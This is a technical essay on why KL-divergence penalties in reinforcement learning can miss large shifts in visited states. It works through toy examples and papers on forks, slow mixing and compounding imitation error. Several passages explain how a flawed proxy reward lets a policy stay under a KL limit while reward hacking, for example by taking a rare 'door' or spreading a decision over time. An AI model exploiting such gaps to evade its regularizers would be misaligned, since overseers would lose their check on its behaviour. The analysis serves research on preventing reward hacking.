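*Deep Value Model Predictive Control* (2019) outlines a derivation of the integral that divides time into short steps of length dt. Over one step, each policy's next position is normally distributed with variance σ²dt, and the two means differ by (f − f₀)dt. The KL between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which here is ½((f − f₀)/σ)² dt. Adding these terms by the chain rule gives the integral. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) shows that the log-ratio of the two path probabilities contains a squared term and a term proportional to the noise. The noise averages to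 zero, so only the squared term remains.

*Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the formula also holds for a walk that stops at a random time, so it covers the walk to an edge. With continuous noise, the walker still ends on the right 98.2% of the time after about 193 seconds, and the KL is 0.96 nats.

Girsanov's theorem compares paths of states, which can give a very different result from comparing actions. Two controllers that always steer at slightly different fixed angles have an infinite action-level KL, because each takes an action the other never takes. But if wind and bumps disturb the vehicle enough to hide the difference in steering, the KL between their paths is small.

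The theorem assumes that the policy can change the drift but not the noise. Kim and Sreenath warn that the simple formula may fail if actions also affect the noise. Suppose the trained policy makes the noise 10% larger. The KL is then about 0.0097 nats per step, however short the step is. At 1,000 steps per second, it adds up to 9.7 nats every second, and this total per second grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

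In many simulators the randomness comes from the policy, which draws a new action at each step, so a shorter step does change the path. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that as the step shrinks, the motion approaches the one produced by averaging over the policy's actions. Suppose the walker moves at one position per second and draws its direction from the same 55/45 distribution 100 times a second. After 1,000 seconds the gap is still 100, but the spread has fallen from 32 to 3.2, and the two policies no longer visit the same places. The per-step KL is still 0.005 nats, but there are 100 times as many steps, so the sum has risen from 5 to 500.

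A threshold on the per-step KL therefore has no meaning without a step length, and step lengths vary. According to *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019), the step may be set by a camera's frame rate, the speed of the actuators, the simulator's clock or the practitioner. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) reports that the standard control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo use steps from 0.008 seconds, for a hopping robot, to 0.05 seconds, for a double pendulum. A limit of 0.005 nats per step would allow 0.625 nats per second for the hopping robot and 0.1 for the double pendulum.

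The discount factor has the same problem. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of 100 steps lasts 0.8 seconds for the hopping robot and 5 seconds for the pendulum. *Policy Optimization for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Yao, 2023) avoids this by discounting per unit of time and replacing visit counts with the discounted time spent in each state. It also replaces the value of a single action with a rate, because an action's effect shrinks to zero as the time it is held shrinks to zero. The equivalent for KL would be to measure divergence in nats per second.

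### When the drift does not build up

The walker's bias accumulates because nothing pulls the walker back toward 0. Suppose, in the version with normally distributed noise, that each step also brings the walker 5% of the way back to 0. The mean then settles where the pull cancels the bias, at 0.1/0.05 = 2 positions to the right, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The total variation distance between the two policies' position distributions levels off at about 0.25. The pull doesn't change the summed KL, which still reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps. In the simulated diabetes example, by contrast, the effect of slightly low doses did build up.

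A short episode ends before the drift overtakes the noise. After 10 steps, the original 55/45 walker is one position ahead on average with a spread of 3.2, and the total variation distance is 0.13. For the drift to build up, the bias also has to keep its direction. A walker that leans right on odd steps and left on even ones has the same divergence of 0.005 nats at every step, but no net drift after any even number of steps.

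Drift can also vanish because the environment mixes quickly, meaning that the agent's current state soon depends very little on its earlier states. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an odd number of states arranged in a ring. One policy moves clockwise with probability ρ and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both end up visiting every state equally often, whatever ρ is, but their trajectories become easier to tell apart as they get longer. At ρ = 0.55, the action-level KL is 0.02 nats per step, or 20 nats over 1,000 steps.

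Liu and colleagues use the ring to explain a problem in estimating one policy's reward from another's data. The usual method weights each recorded trajectory by how much more probable it is under the new policy. The variance of these weights grows exponentially with trajectory length, and by their formula it exceeds 10¹⁷ after 1,000 steps at ρ = 0.55. Their method instead weights each state by how often the new policy visits it relative to the old one, and on the ring this ratio is exactly 1.

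Equal visits don't imply equal reward. In their example, each clockwise move earns 1 and each anticlockwise move earns 0, so at ρ = 0.55 one policy averages 0.55 per step and the other 0.45. The drift disappears from the visits only because the state leaves out the number of laps, and including it would turn the ring back into an endless line.

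## One decisive action and narrow passages between regions

The walker's bias has to keep its direction for hundreds of steps before the visited states separate, but a single action can separate them at once if it leads somewhere the agent doesn't return from. Suppose each run starts in a hallway with a closed door. At the first step, the reference policy opens the door with probability 0.001 and otherwise walks on, while the trained policy always opens it. No later action connects the two sides, and after the first step both policies act identically in every state.

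The action-level KL is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats at the first step and zero at every other step, so it averages 0.0069 nats over 1,000 steps, slightly more than the 55/45 walker's. The trained policy spends 999 of its 1,000 steps behind the door, while the reference policy spends about one step in 1,000 there. The total variation distance between their state visitation distributions is 0.998, compared with about 0.6 for the walker.

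### What a fork costs

If the reference takes an option with probability q and the trained policy always takes it, the summed KL is ln(1/q). If the two sides share no states, the total variation distance between the states after the fork is 1 − q, so

TV = 1 − e^(−KL).

| Summed KL in nats | q | TV after a fork | TV between the walkers' final positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
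| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

At the same summed KL, a steady bias moves the agent's final state more than a fork does if the sum is below about half a nat, and less if it is above.

The fork adds the same total divergence however long the episode is, so the average per step falls as the episode gets longer. A limit of 0.005 nats per step rules out taking the door in a 1,000-step episode but allows it in episodes longer than about 1,380 steps, where the door determines even more of the run.

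Opening the door adds to the KL penalty only once, but the policy can collect a reward behind it at every step. Suppose a flaw in the proxy adds 0.0007 to the reward of each step behind the door, and the penalty is 0.1 times the summed KL. The best policy multiplies the reference odds of opening the door by e^(999 × 0.0007/0.1), or about 1,090, so it opens the door slightly more than half the time. If the flaw adds 0.0014 per step, the policy opens the door 99.9% of the time. If a flaw instead added 0.0007 to the reward for each step the walker takes to the right, the probability of stepping right would only rise from 50% to 50.2%.

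Discounting can hide a decisive action that comes late. At γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of about 0.00007, so a door there adds only 0.0005 nats to the discounted average divergence. The discounted state visitation distribution also shifts by less than 0.01. Both measures therefore understate the harm behind the door if it matters as much at step 500 as at step 1.

### Two rooms with a rarely used exit

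An agent may also be able to leave a region at every step. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and under the reference policy the agent leaves its current room with probability 0.001 per step. It stays for 1,000 steps on average and spends half its time in each room. The trained policy raises the probability of leaving A to 0.01 and changes nothing in B. The average stay is now 100 steps in A and still 1,000 in B, so the share of time spent in A falls from 50% to about 9%.

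The action-level KL in room A is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

and in room B it is zero. Because the trained policy spends only 9% of its time in A, the average is about 0.0013 nats per step, roughly a quarter of the 55/45 walker's.

The shares depend only on the ratio between the two average stays. If the exits are rarer to begin with, a tenfold increase produces the same shift at a lower cost per step:

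| Reference's exit probability, both rooms | Trained policy's exit probability in A | Time in A | Average KL per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.013 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.0013 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00013 |

For any positive limit on the average KL, some environment of this kind still allows this shift. In the last three rows, however, the KL summed over each stay in room A remains about 1.4 nats, because the stays get longer as the KL per step falls. With the third row's exit probabilities, a 1,000-step run that starts in room A has a summed KL of about 2.4 nats. The trained policy spends 17% of that run in A, compared with 72% for the reference.

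### Why slow mixing makes visits sensitive

A policy's stationary distribution is the long-run share of time it spends in each state. In the third row of the table, the trained policy's probability of leaving room A at each step is 0.009 higher than the reference's. The reference is in A half the time, so the total variation distance between the action distributions, averaged over the reference's states, is 0.0045. This is also how much probability shifts from A to B in the first step after the trained policy takes over.

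Most of that extra probability is still in B at the next step. Under the trained policy, 1 − 0.01 − 0.001 = 98.9% of any such difference remains after each step, and each step adds another 0.0045. The total is 0.0045/(1 − 0.989) ≈ 0.41, which equals the drop from 50% to 9%. The same arithmetic applies to the walker that was pulled back toward 0 by 5% per step, but it lost its displacement much faster.

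The 98.9% figure is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the second largest in absolute value determines how slowly the influence of the starting state fades. Meyer (1994), in *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*, calls it well known that, at least for chains of moderate size, a second eigenvalue close to 1 makes some long-run probabilities sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities.

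Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, apply this to policies. They needed a new bound because the guarantees of Schulman and colleagues and of Achiam and colleagues become useless without discounting. Their own derivation starts from an exact identity:

d′ − d = d (P′ − P) Z′.

Here d and d′ are the stationary distributions of the old and new policies, and P and P′ are their transition matrices. The product d(P′ − P) is the shift after one step, which is 0.0045 in the example. The matrix Z′, the fundamental matrix of the new chain, adds up what remains of that shift at all later steps. From this they derive

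TV(d′, d) ≤ (κ − 1) × (average TV between the action distributions),

where the average runs over the old policy's states and κ is Kemeny's constant. To compute κ, draw a goal state at random from the stationary distribution and count the average number of steps that the agent needs to reach it. The answer is the same from every starting state.

For the reference policy in room A, the goal is B half the time, which takes 1,000 steps on average to reach. Otherwise the goal is A itself, which the agent revisits after 2 steps on average. So κ = 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 2 = 501. For the trained policy, which leaves A sooner, κ is about 92. The bound is then 91 × 0.0045 = 0.41, which equals the actual shift. Zhang and Ross state their result with the largest κ of any policy in the environment, but their proof also works with the new policy's own κ, which is used here.

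Kemeny's constant also grows with the number of states, even if the environment mixes immediately. Suppose there are 1,000 cells and the agent's action picks the next cell directly, with the same probabilities wherever the agent is. Each position is then independent of the previous one, and the visited states shift by exactly as much as the actions do. But κ is 1,000 because a particular cell is hard to hit by chance, and the bound therefore overstates the shift by a factor of 999.

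*Sensitivity and convergence of uniformly ergodic Markov chains* derives bounds from the ergodicity coefficient, which doesn't have this problem. After a given number of steps, the coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the position distributions of two agents that follow the same policy from different starting states. Its sum over all steps, including the start, is 91 for the two rooms and 1 for the 1,000 cells, the correct multiplier in both cases.

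No finite multiplier works for the door in the hallway, because the two sides never reconnect and the average KL over an endless run is zero. Zhang and Ross assume an ergodic environment for their main result. An extension in their appendix allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good, but it still requires all runs to end up in the same region, so neither result covers the door.

### Which actions the environment magnifies

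Results of this kind bound the effect of a change by multiplying its size by a single number for the whole chain. *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) defines a condition number as any number κ for which the change in the stationary distribution is at most κ times the change in the transition matrix. A high condition number means that some small change could have a large effect, but it doesn't show which one.

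Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) write in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* that in many chains of practical interest, the stationary distribution is extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others. In their example from statistical physics, all eight condition numbers they examine grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while many of the individual sensitivities stay bounded.

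The two rooms can show the same contrast if each has two chairs and the agent picks one at every step it stays in the room. The reference policy picks either chair with equal probability. A policy that picks the left chair 55% of the time has an average KL of about 0.005 nats per step and shifts the state visitation distribution by 0.05. The policy that leaves room A more often has about a quarter of that KL but shifts the distribution by 0.41.

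A formula by Thiede and colleagues explains the difference. Suppose a policy slightly raises the probability of moving from state i to state j, at the expense of staying in i. Per unit of added probability, the long-run share of i falls by

(share of i)² × (average number of steps from j back to i).

A small increase in the probability of exiting room A lowers A's share by about 0.5² × 1,000 = 250 times as much, so an increase of 0.0001 lowers it by about 0.025. An action has a large effect if the agent can often take it and then needs a long time to get back. Moving to the other chair has little effect because the agent usually returns within a few steps.

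*Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) shows that all stationary probabilities react in essentially the same way to changes in the transitions. This result and that of Thiede and colleagues can both hold for the same chain, though they seem to conflict, because Ipsen and Meyer compare how different states' probabilities respond, whereas Thiede and colleagues compare the effects of changing different transitions.

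The time needed to reach a state also limits the relative change in its share. *Markov chain sensitivity measured by mean first passage times* (2001) reviews a bound on this change, equal to the size of the change in the transitions times the longest average time needed to reach the state from any other state. For the change from the trained policy back to the reference, the bound is 0.009 × 1,000 = 9 for room A and 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 for room B. The actual relative changes are half as large. A's share rises from 9% to 50%, an increase of 4.5 times its starting value, and B's falls by 45%.

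### Proposition 3.1 and the action never taken

In the examples so far, the trained policy takes an unusual action more often than the reference does. A policy can also cause a large shift in visited states by never taking an action that the reference takes occasionally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use such a policy in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* to prove the first part of their Proposition 3.1, the earlier result that a policy can lose nearly all of its return at an arbitrarily small average KL.

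Their environment has two states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state. One action keeps it there and earns nothing. The other earns 1 and moves the agent to the second state, where it stays forever and earns 1 or nearly 1 at every step. The reference policy leaves the first state with a small probability p per step, and the other policy never leaves.

Write c₁ for the limit on the average KL and 1 − δ for the loss of return to be achieved. The proof chooses

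γ = 1 − (δ/2)(1 − e^(−c₁)) and p = 2(1 − γ)/δ.

With c₁ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, γ is about 0.9995, so the effective horizon is about 2,010 steps, and p is about 0.00995. The reference policy leaves the first state after about 100 steps on average and spends about 95% of its discounted time in the second, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.95. Its return is therefore at least 0.90 whichever action it takes there, while the policy that never leaves the first state has a return of zero.

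The action-level KL in the first state is ln(1/(1−p)), or about 0.01 nats for p = 0.01. The policy never visits the second state, so the average KL over the states it visits is also about 0.01. When p is small, never taking an action that the reference takes with probability p adds only about p nats, while always taking it adds ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats here.

However, a divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to a discounted sum of about 20 nats over the effective horizon. The reference policy would have a probability of about two in a billion of staying in the first state for 2,010 steps in a row. After only 300 steps, an observer would have 20-to-1 evidence that the other policy was in control.

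Lowering the limit doesn't reduce the sum below 20 nats, because the environment has to change with it:

| Limit on the average KL | Effective horizon | Reference's probability of leaving | Discounted summed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 210 | 0.095 | 21.0 |
| 0.01 | 2,010 | 0.00995 | 20.1 |
| 0.001 | 20,010 | 0.0009995 | 20.0 |

In each row, the horizon is about 20 times the average number of steps the reference takes to leave. Staying for that average number of steps adds about 1 nat of divergence, so staying for the whole horizon adds about 20 nats.

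The proposition shows that no single limit on the average KL protects the return across environments of all horizons. A given limit may still work in a given environment, because the proof constructs its environment after the designer fixes c₁, specifically so that this c₁ fails. If the horizon is known in advance, the earlier guarantee from the summed KL still applies.

A loss this large can also occur with a summed KL far below 20 nats. At a single fork where the reference goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, a policy that always goes the wrong way has a loss of 0.9 with a KL of 2.3 nats. Conversely, a moderate change does little harm in the paper's environment. A policy that leaves the first state at half the reference's rate has a summed KL of about 0.28 nats and loses about 0.04 of the return.

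The first part of the proposition doesn't involve a proxy reward either, so it doesn't show whether training would find the bad policy. Training could only be expected to find it if the proxy favoured staying in the first state. Laidlaw and colleagues call the environment a particularly bad case, but argue that realistic environments often have similar problems. The example of the door in the hallway supports that argument more directly than their proof does, because it needs only one unusual action. The second part of the proposition concerns improvements that require a large action divergence, and is the reason the rewards in the second state differ only slightly.

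### Average or maximum KL

If the average KL hides a large change at a fork, a designer could instead limit the largest action-level KL over all states. Schulman and colleagues do this in the theory behind trust region policy optimization. Their proof runs the old and new policies side by side so that they choose the same action as often as possible. If the action distributions are within a total variation distance of α in every state, the two runs disagree with probability at most α at each step. For the door in the hallway, α is 0.999, so the guarantee is practically useless.

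The theory penalizes the maximum KL with the coefficient 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action over the old policy's average. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient is 39,600. A maximum KL of 0.01 nats would then subtract 396 from the guaranteed total reward, although the total can't exceed 100 if rewards are between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues replace this penalty with a limit of 0.01 nats on the average KL.

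Trust Region Policy Optimization reports that limiting the average KL divergence across states works about as well as limiting the maximum, but it compared the two on only one task, because the maximum was tractable only there. The task was cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and the policy was linear with six parameters. Learning was somewhat slower with the maximum. This is weak evidence about states where a single action decides which region the agent enters, because a six-parameter policy can hardly change its action in one state without changing it in many others, so the maximum and the average probably move together. A large neural network can change its behaviour at a doorway between two regions and almost nowhere else.

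The average also has a worst-case guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives one for the algorithm from Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities, and Achiam and colleagues present their guarantee as a principled basis for what had been a heuristic choice. Forks make such guarantees very loose. For the door at γ = 0.999, the average total variation distance between the action distributions is 0.000999. Multiplying by γ/(1−γ) = 999 gives 0.998, the correct shift in visited states. If we know only that the average KL is 0.0069 nats, the inequalities allow an average distance of up to 0.059, and the bound on the shift becomes 59. Most of the looseness comes from Jensen's inequality, which is loosest when the divergence is concentrated in a few states.

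Applied to examples over 1,000 steps, the measures give very different pictures:

| Example | Average KL | Maximum KL | Summed KL | Shift in visited states (TV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door to a separate region | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.998 |
| Door to a detour that rejoins after 5 steps | 0.0069 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.005 |
| 55/45 walker | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Two rooms, starting in A | 0.0024 | 0.014 | 2.4 | 0.54 |
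| Never leaving the first state in Proposition 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 |

The maximum identifies the two doors but doesn't distinguish the harmful door from the harmless detour. It is also low in the last three rows, where the visited states shift by more than half. A maximum over all states can raise false alarms about states that neither policy visits. Taking the maximum only over states in the trained policy's runs avoids this and still detects the door, since every run goes through it.

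A policy can also stay under a limit on the maximum per-step KL by spreading a decision over time. On the coastal road, where the reference makes the turn with a probability of one in a million per step, turning with certainty at step 100 gave a KL of 13.8 nats. Suppose the trained policy instead turns with probability 0.01 at every step until the car has left the road. The KL at each step before the turn is then 0.082 nats, which is under a limit of 0.1 nats. The car still leaves the road in more than 99.99% of runs, after 100 steps on average. The expected sum is 8.2 nats, which is also lower than 13.8, because the reference has many chances to make the turn.

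Schulman and colleagues mention an older method, relative entropy policy search, that constrains the joint distribution of states and actions rather than the action distribution in each state. The KL between these joint distributions distinguishes the two doors in the table, at about 6.9 nats for the door to a separate region and about 0.04 nats for the detour. Schulman and colleagues avoid this constraint because it requires a compute-intensive nonlinear optimization within each update.

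If the transition probabilities are known, a designer could also use the sensitivities from Thiede and colleagues to find the narrow passages before training and monitor the policy's actions there. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, which is practical for a grid of a few thousand cells but not for a simulator whose states are camera images.

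## Errors that feed back through unstable or unfamiliar states

In the hallway example, the policies disagreed only once, at the door. But the size of a disagreement often depends on the state, which in turn depends on earlier disagreements. A driver who overcorrects slightly ends up further from the middle of the lane, makes a larger correction and overshoots by more. Errors in a loop like this can grow exponentially, whereas the walker's drift grew only in proportion to time. The average KL then depends heavily on which policy's states are used to compute it.

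### A system that runs away

Suppose x is a vehicle's sideways position relative to the middle of the lane, and each action is a sideways push that is added to x. The reference policy pushes by −0.05x on average and the trained policy by +0.05x, and both add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reference policy therefore multiplies x by 0.95 at each step, and the trained policy multiplies it by 1.05. Every run starts at x = 0.

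The two push distributions have the same variance, and their means differ by 0.1x, so the action-level KL is (0.1x)²/2 = 0.005x². It is the same whichever policy comes first, which leaves only the choice of states:

| Step | Reference's spread | Trained policy's spread | KL on the reference's states | KL on the trained policy's states | TV between positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.033 | 0.081 | 0.21 |
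| 20 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 0.045 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 36 | 0.051 | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 411 | 0.051 | 843 | 0.98 |

The reference's variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3, so the KL on its states levels off at about 0.05 nats per step. The trained policy's variance eventually grows by about 10% per step, and the KL on its own states grows with it. Over the first 100 steps, the KL adds up to 4.6 nats on the reference's states and about 8,200 nats on the trained policy's.

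A policy that multiplies the position by 0.85 also differs from the reference by 0.1x, so it has the same KL on the reference's states, but it keeps the vehicle closer to the middle than the reference does. On its own states the KL is about 0.018 nats per step, and the total variation distance at step 100 is 0.25 instead of 0.98. The KL on the reference's states measures how much the two policies disagree, but not whether the disagreement sends the vehicle inward or outward. It also barely reflects how fast the vehicle escapes. Raising the multiplier from 1.05 to 1.10 roughly doubles the KL on the reference's states, to 0.12 nats per step, but multiplies the KL on the trained policy's states at step 100 by about 12,000.

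This is all consistent with the earlier limits. The 4.6 nats are the KL between the two trajectory distributions with the reference first, so the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality allows a total variation distance of up to 0.995. A designer who added up the KL over whole runs would know that the visited states might change almost completely, but not whether the vehicle ends up 10 positions from the middle or 400.

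### Stored data and fresh rollouts

Researchers call a measurement on-policy if it uses new runs, or rollouts, of the policy being measured, and off-policy if it uses another policy's runs. With stored runs of the reference policy, a designer can check a new policy without letting it drive, but the check covers only states the reference visited.

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 if the vehicle ends a 100-step run more than 100 positions from the middle, and the penalty is 0.1 times the summed KL. The trained policy earns this reward in 81% of its runs, and the reference almost never does. A penalty computed on stored reference data subtracts 0.46, so the trained policy still scores higher than the reference. A penalty computed on fresh rollouts subtracts about 820.

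Trust region policy optimization falls between these cases, because its old policy is the one from the previous update, not a fixed reference. With 100-step runs and its limit of 0.01 nats, an update can change the multiplier by at most 0.047 if it starts from the reference, but by at most 0.0023 if it starts from a multiplier of 1.04, because that policy's runs already go much further out. Fresh data therefore slow the policy's movement away from the reference as it becomes less stable, but don't stop it, because the limit applies to each update and not to the total distance.

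Fresh rollouts can also miss rare failures. If a policy loses control in one run out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing no such run.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

The same problem is well known in imitation learning, where the expert takes the place of the reference. Behavioural cloning trains only on states from the expert's runs, but the imitator's own actions influence which states it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this violates the standard supervised learning assumption that training and test cases come from the same distribution. They showed that errors compound as a result and derived a bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the horizon.

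Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of the expert's runs, and let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1. The expected number of disagreements in a run is εT, so the probability of at least one is at most εT. Up to the first disagreement, the imitator's run is the same as the expert's. After that, the imitator may be in states that no demonstration covers, and it can lose up to T in reward. The expected loss is therefore at most εT × T = εT². If each error reduced the reward only on the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be at most εT.

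Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing that the quadratic bound is tight in environments with only three states. For example, the states could be a start, a good room that earns 1 per step and a bad room that earns nothing, with no way to switch rooms. The expert always chooses the good room. Suppose the imitator chooses the bad room with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistake on the expert's states. Over 100 steps, its average error is ε = 0.001 per step. If the wrong choice also forfeits the first step's reward, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is exactly εT². Over 1,000 steps, an imitator with the same average error could choose the bad room every time.

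Errors spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage. If the imitator leaves the road with probability 0.001 at every step and then stays in a ditch, it loses 4.9 of 100 on average. At a probability of 0.0001, the average loss is 0.5 in a 100-step run and 48 in a 1,000-step run, so a run ten times as long loses nearly a hundred times as much.

The loss would be far smaller if the imitator could get out of the ditch. Foster and colleagues describe this with a recoverability parameter, μ, the most future reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to return to the road, μ is about 5. An imitator that acted like the expert in the ditch would lose at most about 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5. But the expert never drives into the ditch, so its demonstrations don't show how to get out.

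Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, which addresses this problem. It runs the imitator, asks the expert for the right action in each state the imitator reaches, and retrains on the answers. Its guarantee concerns performance on the observations that the learned policy itself produces. DAgger thus corresponds to measuring KL on fresh rollouts, although it needs an expert available to answer. When μ stays constant as the horizon T grows, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T. In the two-room example, even the expert can't undo the wrong choice, so μ is as large as T and the bound is still quadratic.

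### Errors per run instead of errors per step

Foster and colleagues trace much of the horizon problem to how the standard analysis counts errors. They replace the average error per step with the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. In the two-room example, this probability is 0.1. Multiplying it by the largest possible total reward, 100, gives the exact loss of 10. In the ditch version, the probability is 0.095, so the loss can be at most 9.5, and the actual loss is 4.9.

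With this measure, the designer can use either the expert's runs or the imitator's, because the probability that the two policies disagree at least once is the same on both. The probability that they agree at every step is the sum, over all runs, of the environment's probabilities times both policies' probabilities of the actions taken, and swapping the policies doesn't change that sum.

A common training loss keeps this probability small. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's action, summed over the run. With discrete actions, its average equals the summed KL on the expert's states, with the expert first, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the imitator. Foster and colleagues prove that an imitator trained this way loses at most

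8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrated runs. The result assumes that the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

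Dependence on the horizon T returns if the policy has separate parameters for every step, because the number of candidate policies then grows exponentially with T. It also returns if no candidate matches the expert and the designer measures the mismatch per step.

A third exception matters more for KL penalties, because most reference policies are partly random. Two copies of the same 50/50 policy disagree somewhere in almost every run, so the probability of a disagreement is no longer a useful measure. Foster and colleagues instead measure the distance between the trajectory distributions. They prove that when the expert is random and there are rewards at every step, the learner may need a number of demonstrations that grows with T², even to choose between two candidate policies.

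### When actions are continuous

The guarantee for deterministic experts also requires the imitator to have a good chance of matching the expert's actions exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learned angle is almost never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple regression problem. With n examples, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but its answer still differs from the correct one with probability 1. The distance per run is then at its maximum for every imperfect imitator, however small its errors.

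The paper's main result is that an imitator can be forced into errors that grow exponentially, even in systems that look safe. In these systems, the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control.

The proof centers on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, and the expert's runs stay on the line where the first coordinate is zero. An imitator that copies the expert on that line cancels an interaction between the coordinates that helps keep the first system stable when no action is applied. The imitator then has to correct its own deviations in the first coordinate. Let a be its push per unit of deviation, and let μ, a number between 0 and ½ (unrelated to the recoverability parameter), set the strength of the effect. In the first system, deviations shrink only if a is below −μ. In the second,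 they shrink only if a is above −μ/4. No a satisfies both conditions, so in at least one system a deviation grows by a factor of at least 1 + μ/4 per step. At μ = ½, this factor multiplies a deviation by about 130,000 over 100 steps.

The full theorem covers any imitator whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose noise doesn't depend on the state. In the worst case, the imitator's loss when it runs for T steps is at least 1.05^T times its error on the expert's states, up to a constant and a ceiling. At 200 steps, 1.05^T is about 17,000. When the system is unstable without an expert in control, the factor can be 2^T, and no choice of policy avoids it. The result doesn't depend on the training method, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored data and a known reward. It assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions.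 A learner that knew this could restrict itself to stable policies.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained imitators on a system built for the proof. They measured the squared error of the actions on the expert's states and the system's maximum deviation in a direction where the expert stays at zero. During one training run with 32-step episodes, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the maximum deviation rose. Over long runs, random actions that ignored the state did better than any learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless something amplifies its deviations. Committing to 4 or 8 actions before observing the state again also helped, which they attribute to the system's stability while those actions run.

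This experiment measured where the system went along one coordinate, as well as its reward, but not the full state visitation distribution. It did not measure KL, but if both policies added the same Gaussian noise, the KL would be proportional to the squared distance between their average actions.

### Small changes in loss and large swings in reward

A system built for a proof may be an unusually bad case. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied imitation in standard simulated robots and made the task as easy as they could. Their main task was Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure must walk without falling. The expert was a deterministic policy trained by reinforcement learning, and they recorded 1,000 of its runs, each 1,000 steps long. They trained neural networks on 900 runs and used the other 100 to check the imitation loss, the distance between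 the imitator's actions and the expert's.

The loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward did not rise smoothly. In tests of the network after every update over part of the training, the reward varied by more than 50% of its maximum while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. For many pairs of checkpoints, the one with the lower loss earned less reward.

They then took two checkpoints and moved the network's parameters in small steps along two directions, testing about 40,000 policies around each checkpoint. Good and bad policies lay close together, while the imitation loss over the same region was nearly a flat slope. The experiment compared parameter distance with action error and reward. It did not measure state visitation or KL, which is infinite between deterministic policies wherever their actions differ. A change in reward implies a change in the state-action occupancy,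 but it doesn't show which states the walker reached.

The swings persisted even with fresh data at every training step, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain them. Block and colleagues attribute them to random noise in each training update, which the feedback between policy and robot amplifies. In their theoretical example, a policy error proportional to a small number δ adds only about δ² per step to the loss, but its effect on reward grows exponentially with δ times the horizon. An error that makes a deviation grow by 1% per step multiplies it by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

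Averaging the parameters over recent updates suppressed most of the swings without changing the loss:

| Network | Final imitation loss | Range of reward during mid-training | Range with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Four-layer transformer | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Rewards are given as fractions of the expert's average reward. The losses with and without averaging agree to three decimal places, so a designer could not have used the loss to tell which training run was stable.

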